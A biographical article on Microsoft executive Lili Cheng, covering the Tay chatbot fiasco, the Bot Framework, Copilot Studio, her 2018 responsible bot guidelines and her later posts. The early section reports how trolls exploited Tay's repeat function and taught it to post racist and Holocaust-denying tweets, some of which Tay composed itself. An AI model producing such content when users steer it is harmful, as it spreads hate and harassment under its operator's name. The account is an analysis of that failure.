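Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. Within hours, users were steering it towards race and politics. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots and explained how to use its repeat function. Tay praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had already been the target of a harassment campaign. Some of these tweets repeated users' words, but Tay composed some of the worst itself. It sent more than 90,000 tweets, nearly a hundred a minute if they were spread over its first 16 hours, which was too many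 for staff to have read before they went out.

After those 16 hours, Microsoft took Tay offline. Its last message, preserved in Snopes' *The saga of Twitter bot Tay* (2016), said it needed sleep. Microsoft first called Tay a "machine learning project" and attributed its inappropriate replies to the conversations people were having with it. The company later blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In an apology published on Friday 25 March, Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said Microsoft was deeply sorry and would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

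Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay during testing, then withdrew it after it posted some tweets about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The same day, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented the company's plans for bots at Build, its conference for developers. He said that bots should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful, and that Tay "was not up to these marks", according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. In December Microsoft introduced a successor called Zo. Fortune (2016) quotes an exchange in which a user asked Zo whether it had any family, and it replied that it had recorded the television comedy *Modern Family*.

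Several Microsoft groups shared responsibility for Tay. Neff and Nagy write that FUSE Labs and Bing built it using the Beijing team's technology. Fast Company, in a 2016 interview excerpted by Microsoft, says that FUSE developed Tay and calls it one of Cheng's chatbots. Lee answered for Tay publicly as head of Microsoft Research. Cheng was therefore accountable as director of one of the two groups that built Tay, but the published accounts do not establish who approved the repeat function or chose to launch on Twitter.

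### Cheng's lesson and the critics

Two weeks after the launch, Cheng discussed Tay with Ina Fried of Recode. According to Women of IxD, her main point was that "the lesson of Tay isn't that bots are bad" but that "more thought needs to be given to the humans who use them". She said a large part of the problem concerned conversation and social norms. She told Fast Company that her projects over twenty years had been "social, interactive, high risk, and ambiguous", which makes Tay sound like a known risk of her work. A year later, she discussed what Microsoft had learned with Richard Waters on the Financial Times podcast *Engineering your own chatbot* (2017), which also covered how future assistants might adapt to each user.

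Her remark to Recode may mean that Tay failed because people behaved badly, or that the designers had not thought enough about how people behave. The second reading would be a criticism of her own side, and it is the point the critics mostly made, far more sharply.

Quinn wrote that any designer who isn't asking how a product could hurt someone has failed. The researcher Caroline Sinders argued that if users can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw". She considered it a major oversight to release a bot that learns from strangers on Twitter, which had a long history of harassment. Bryson (2016), an AI researcher, wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that "Microsoft certainly should have known better" because the established state of the art was higher, but she credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake.

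There was plenty of evidence that such abuse was foreseeable. Hoffer, who had worked on SmarterChild, a popular chatbot of the early 2000s, told The Daily Dot that its users had tried to talk it into having sex with them. Microsoft had bought the company behind SmarterChild in 2007. Neff and Nagy also cite a 2001 study in which people talking to computer characters tended to dominate them, be rude to them and assume they were stupid. Cheng had spent two decades on software for conversation between strangers, so her lab was better placed than most to expect this.

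The best argument for blaming Tay's failure mainly on users and their surroundings is Xiaoice, which used similar technology and had run in China for about two years without a comparable disaster. However, the Chinese services were less public than Twitter, so a troll had a smaller audience, and they were censored, as Santa Clara University's *A tale of two chatbots* points out. The comparison suggests that the setting matters a great deal, but it doesn't excuse Tay's design, since Microsoft chose to release it on Twitter.

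It is harder to say how Microsoft should have designed Tay. Ingram (2016) noted that Tay did not appear to have even basic word filters. The bot maker Darius Kazemi said in Wordyard's *What does it mean to build bots ethically* (2016) that its creators should have run "a million iterations", read as many as they could and designed out what they disliked. This would have caught faults in Tay's ordinary replies, but it would have shown what hostile users could teach Tay only if some testers had acted as trolls. Alex Champandard, who ran his own Twitter bot, thought Microsoft had been naive but doubted that any list of banned words could solve the problem. He told Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that a list of permitted replies would work but would remove the randomness that made such a bot interesting.

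Champandard's objection applies to open-ended replies but doesn't defend the repeat function, which let anyone publish anything under Microsoft's name. Microsoft would have lost very little by removing it, and the critics are plainly right about that feature. Cheng's lesson holds up if "more thought" means more thought by the designers before release, but it is weak as an explanation if it blames the public.

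### The Bot Framework

Cheng's lab also had a much more cautious bot project, the Bot Framework, which Microsoft announced at Build a week after Tay's launch. Bruner (2016), in *Lili Cheng on bot personalities*, says her team was responsible for it. Each messaging service had its own format and rules for outside programs, so a developer who wanted a bot on Slack, Skype and Kik had to write and maintain three connections. The framework addressed this with a code library for writing the conversation, called Bot Builder, and an online service called the Bot Connector, which handled the messaging services. It also had a public directory of finished bots.

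Suppose a customer on Slack, a workplace chat service, writes to a restaurant's bot, "A large mushroom pizza, please." Slack passes the text to the Bot Connector, along with codes that identify the customer and the conversation. The Connector converts all this into a message in the framework's common format, which has the same fields for every chat service. It then sends the message over the web to the developer's program, which may run on Azure or on any other server with a web address. The program first checks the sender's credentials to prevent anyone else from posing as the Connector.

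Now the developer's code has to work out what the customer wants. A simple bot might only look for the word "pizza". A more capable one could send the sentence to LUIS, a language service in Microsoft's Cognitive Services, a set of ready-made AI functions for developers. The developer would already have given LUIS a list of possible intentions, each with example sentences. LUIS uses what it has learned from these examples to return the most likely intention, here ordering a pizza, and a confidence score. It also picks out the details the developer specified, here "large" as the size and "mushroom" as the topping.

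The code has a size and a topping but no address, so it selects the question that the developer wrote for this case. It returns the question in the common format to the Connector, which converts it into a Slack message and delivers it. Meanwhile, the bot saves its place in the conversation. When the customer replies with a street name, the message takes the same route, and the program uses the saved record to treat it as the missing address, not a new request. To offer the same bot on Skype, the developer registers it for that service and keeps most of the code unchanged.

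LUIS used machine learning to interpret the customer's sentence, but the developer decided what the bot could say. Popular Science's *Microsoft Thinks Everyone Should Have An Army Of Bots* explains that developers had to code each interaction by hand, and suggests that this could help prevent another Tay. A troll could confuse the pizza bot but could not easily teach it a new opinion. The bot could also handle only what its developer had foreseen, so the first bots in Microsoft's directory were modest. One chatted about the news, another captioned pictures, and a third searched for images.

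## Corporate vice president and research director, 2017–2026

In 2017 Cheng became a corporate vice president in AI and Research, a division Microsoft had formed the year before by combining Microsoft Research with several AI product teams. Cordova's profile of her in *AI Industry Accelerators* (2024) dates the promotion to 2017. The profile is wrong about when she joined Microsoft, but Women of IxD also lists her as a vice president by 2017.

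She kept the Bot Framework and took on much more. In an older biography, Microsoft Research describes her as responsible for the company's "AI developer platform", which included Cognitive Services for vision, speech, language, knowledge and search. A developer could send a speech recording to Microsoft's servers and get back text, without training a model. Customers could also adapt some of the services with their own data, so a fast-food chain, for example, could tailor the speech service to take orders in a noisy drive-through. The platform also drew on two lower-level tools, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit for deep learning and Azure virtual machines, but it is less clear that Cheng was responsible for these.

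In December 2017, Cheng wrote in Microsoft's *Announcing the general availability of Azure Bot Service and Language Understanding* that more than 760,000 developers in 60 countries were using Cognitive Services, and that over 240,000 had signed up for Azure Bot Service, the commercial version of her lab's bot tools. Eleven months later, according to Packt Hub, Microsoft put the number of developers on the Bot Framework at over 360,000. If that count measures the same thing as the 240,000 sign-ups, which is uncertain, the number grew by about half in under a year. Signing up also doesn't mean building a working bot, and in the 2017 post Cheng counted only "thousands" of customers who were developing applications with the bot or language service.

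### From Azure Bot Service to Copilot Studio

Developers using the original Bot Framework had to find a server for their bot. Azure Bot Service, which Microsoft launched in November 2016 and fully released in December 2017, provided one. Microsoft's *Azure Bot Service and Language Understanding (LUIS)* (2017) describes the service as combining hosting with the framework's connections to messaging services. Developers could start from a template, such as a form or a list of questions and answers, and write, run and connect the bot in one place. The delivery company UPS had a prototype in five weeks. Its chief information and engineering officer then asked for a finished version within two months, and the team delivered a bot that answered questions about shipments, rates and UPS locations by text or voice.

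Customers still needed a programmer to use the templates, which at first came in C# and Node.js (a form of JavaScript). In May 2018 Cheng announced nearly a hundred new features for language, bots, speech and translation. VentureBeat's *Azure Bot Service launches tools to enhance conversational AI* reports that developers could now also use Python and Java. The experimental additions included Project Conversation Learner, which let a developer teach a bot from examples and past conversations, and Project Personality Chat, which supplied small talk. Both reduced the hand-coding that had made the first bots laborious to build but also hard to corrupt.

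People could build bots in Power Virtual Agents without writing code. Cheng, by then corporate vice president of conversational AI, explained its purpose in 2021 in Microsoft's *The future of bot building*. She wrote that companies wanted more bots than their programmers could make, and cited a survey in which 68% of executives reported a shortage of developers and AI experts. She also thought that the people who knew a subject should write the bot's answers directly, which Power Virtual Agents allowed. Microsoft hosted the finished bots.

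One of her examples is a legal operations trainee at Syngenta, an agricultural company, who had no technical background but helped create a chatbot that finds documents and training materials for the legal team. At the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, the IT staff set up the system, and each department then decided how the bot should answer questions about its own work.

From May 2021, programmers could extend a Power Virtual Agents bot with code written in Bot Framework Composer, a design tool from the older product line. A bot built without code could also use one built with Azure Bot Service for a particular task, and Microsoft was testing a way for Azure bots to use those built without code.

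Copilot Studio, the successor to Power Virtual Agents, added generative AI, which composes an answer when a question arrives, so customers don't have to write each reply in advance. Customers can also use it to build agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In July 2024, Warren wrote in *Inside Microsoft, nobody really owns Copilot* that Microsoft was promising businesses assistants that could "work like virtual employees". This was a much larger promise for a company that had used the older tools to answer questions about deliveries. The assistants were also harder to test before release because nobody had written their replies.

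Cheng led the Copilot Studio team and the Emerging Technology Group in Microsoft's business applications organisation. RGP's *An Interview with Lili Cheng* describes her as instrumental in bringing generative AI into Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, and into frontline work. This description comes from the interviewer's introduction and is probably generous. Warren reports that separate teams were responsible for the Office, consumer and business Copilots at the time, with no single leader over all of them. Cheng worked on the business side, under Charles Lamanna.

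### Chief technology officer

In July 2024, Microsoft added the engineers behind its sales, marketing and customer service tools to Lamanna's organisation and renamed it Business & Industry Copilot. He told staff that the organisation's assistants had more than 2 million active users. Microsoft's *Charles Lamanna* lists its products, which included the Dynamics 365 business applications, the Power Platform for building software with little or no code, and Copilot Studio.

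Cheng became the organisation's chief technology officer the following summer. *Microsoft’s LinkedIn chief to run office group in AI shakeup* (Day, 2025) reported on 4 June 2025 that a reorganisation had put the head of LinkedIn, Ryan Roslansky, in charge of Office. It also moved Lamanna's group closer to the Office teams. According to Warren's *Microsoft’s LinkedIn chief is now running Office*, Lamanna announced in a separate memo that Cheng would take the "newly expanded role" of chief technology officer from 2 July. Dan Lewis, who took over Copilot Studio, had co-founded the trucking technology company Convoy and returned to Microsoft only that February, according to CRN's *20 Big Microsoft Executive Hires So Far In 2025* (2025).

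In Cheng's current biography, Microsoft calls her former post "CTO of the Business Applications Group in Cloud & AI" and describes the work as "creating and overseeing Copilot Studio", along with designing AI for sales, service, finance and frontline staff. This combines two jobs. She ran Copilot Studio before July 2025, and Lewis ran it while she was chief technology officer. By then, the group had also changed its name and was leaving the Cloud and AI division. "Creating" is fair if it means she led the teams behind Copilot Studio and its predecessors. Vik Singh led the applications for sales, service and finance in 2024, so her part in those is harder to judge.

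### Her views and the 2018 guidelines

In 2017, Cheng said her aim was to bring conversational AI to "every developer and every organization on the planet". A year later, at an event held by the chipmaker Micron, she spoke about why this was difficult. "People aren't binary," she said. "They're messy." Micron's *Conversational AI* (2019) summarises her argument that human conversation isn't linear, so a bot needs memory and has to adapt as the conversation goes on. Her example of success was still Xiaoice, which Micron credits with more than 650 million users. That is over thirty times the number registered in 2016, so the figure may well be based on a looser measure than registration.

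Her most detailed public position is a set of ten guidelines for responsible bots, which she announced on 14 November 2018 in a post for Microsoft (2018). Her part in them is well supported. A training module, Microsoft's *Summary and resources*, calls the full document "Lili Cheng's publication". In the announcement, though, she writes that "we" developed the guidelines through work across the company and by listening to customers and partners, so she was probably not the only author. They ask developers to do the following:

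1. Define the bot's purpose, and take special care if it will affect matters such as health care, education, employment or finance.
2. Tell users that they are dealing with a bot, and make its limitations easy to find.
3. Hand the conversation to a person when it goes beyond what the bot can do.
4. Respect cultural norms and guard against misuse, for example by filtering offensive messages.
5. Make the bot reliable, and keep measuring its reliability after release.
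6. Treat people fairly.
7. Respect users' privacy.
8. Handle data securely.
9. Make the bot accessible.
10. Accept responsibility for it.

Much of this reads like a response to Tay. Cheng tells developers to design against abuse from the start and to keep a bot to its job. She writes that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. The training module has a blunter instruction, to "make doubly sure that users can't make it evil". The guidelines put the duty on the developer, which her 2016 remark about Tay had not clearly done. Her announcement lists Cortana and Zo among the products from which Microsoft learned these lessons, but it leaves out Tay.

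Cheng argues for the guidelines mainly on commercial grounds. People won't use technology that they don't trust, she writes, and a bot that betrays a customer's trust damages the company behind it. This argument gives a business less reason to follow the guidelines when harm to users stays hidden or costs the business nothing. She goes beyond it in one respect, asking developers of bots that deal with jobs, money or health to stop and consider whether the situation needs a person's "judgement, expertise and empathy".

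The guidelines were voluntary, and Cheng called them a work in progress. Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI*, a follow-up from 2019, gives one example of their use. A marketing team was building an assistant to e-mail potential customers and find out whether they were interested in Microsoft's products. The team first wrote down the assistant's tasks, the expected benefits and the awkward cases it might meet. If the assistant could not tell what a customer wanted, or got a question outside its program, it flagged the conversation for a member of staff. For instance, if a student asked about a product with no intention of buying it, a person would reply through the assistant. The team also used a dashboard to track how accurately the assistant recognised customers' intentions.

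These precautions are sensible, and the hand-off to staff is a practical measure. But Microsoft chose the example, and a sales assistant is an easy case. It provides little evidence of how the guidelines would work for a bot that gives medical information or one that strangers are trying to corrupt.

The guidelines are in some tension with Cheng's wish to let everybody build bots. As more people without technical training build them, the guidelines depend more on people who may never have thought about misuse or data security. Her 2021 post on Power Virtual Agents does not discuss this or mention the guidelines. She could have answered that Microsoft hosts those bots itself, which makes it easier to give every customer the same protections. She did write that hosting provided "consistent infrastructure", but she was discussing the bots' quality rather than their safety.

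Cheng's statements in these years are about individual bots: whether they are honest about being bots, whether they make mistakes, who can abuse them and when a person should step in. Searches on her name, her posts and the guidelines found nothing by her on wider risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. But none of those searches targeted that question, so she may have discussed it in an interview or on a panel.

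### Microsoft Research Americas

Cheng has since returned to research as corporate vice president and managing director of Microsoft Research Americas, which has four laboratories. The Redmond lab has the broadest programme, with fundamental research across science and computing. Microsoft says the northeastern labs concentrate on machine learning and on how AI affects the economy and society. The work on AI's effects is close to the social computing that Cheng brought to Microsoft Research in 2001, although she now manages a far wider range of research.

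Microsoft does not say when Cheng started her research post. She became chief technology officer of Lamanna's group in July 2025, and her Microsoft biography listed the research post by April 2026, so she moved between those dates. Some profiles give her previous job as her current one because older biographies that present her as head of Copilot Studio are still online.

The leadership above her changed at about the same time. In March 2026 GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy would replace Peter Lee as head of Microsoft Research. Lee, who had apologised for Tay ten years earlier, became president of Microsoft Science, according to AI Engineer's *Microsoft Research*. Cheng kept her post, which her biography still listed on 30 July. On 1 October Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee was leaving Microsoft.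 This should not have affected Cheng directly, because Lee had already handed over the research organisation.

In November, Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab moved to Microsoft AI, a separate part of the company. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* reports that Langford, a machine-learning researcher, objected that Microsoft AI favoured scaling up models over his kind of research. Microsoft Research replied that the lab would continue its work. Cheng's biography does not name AI Frontiers among her four labs, so the move does not indicate that she has left. She very probably still holds the post, but the latest firm confirmation is from July.

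### Honors, teaching and advisory work

The National Academy of Engineering elected Cheng in February 2021, in a class of 104 new members and 24 international members. Election is among the highest distinctions in American engineering. The citation in the academy's *Class of 2021* (2021) honours her "scientific and industrial leadership in user interface design, social computing, and computing education", but does not mention conversational AI, which was in her job title that year. The academy seems to have recognised her earlier work at least as much as her work on bots.

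Business Insider included Cheng in its 2017 list of the 43 most powerful female engineers, and NYU Tisch reports that she ranked 31st. The list came out in February, and another Microsoft executive, Peggy Johnson, ranked first, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft’s Peggy Johnson tops list of most powerful female engineers of 2017* (2017). Johnson ran business development and had helped to negotiate the purchase of LinkedIn, so the ranking evidently reflected corporate influence as well as engineering. NYU Tisch's profile of Cheng for its 2016 gala describes her career and doesn't mention an award.

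Cheng has taught at both of her old schools, New York University's Tisch School of the Arts and Cornell's architecture school, and at Harvard's Graduate School of Design. The NYU Tisch profile lists only New York University and Harvard, so she probably taught at Cornell after 2016. Microsoft credits her with co-authoring more than 100 patents.

During Cheng's time at Copilot Studio, her Microsoft biography listed her on the advisory boards of AI4All, which works to bring a wider range of people into AI, and Connected Camps, which offers online learning. Neither board appears in her current biography, so she may no longer serve on them.
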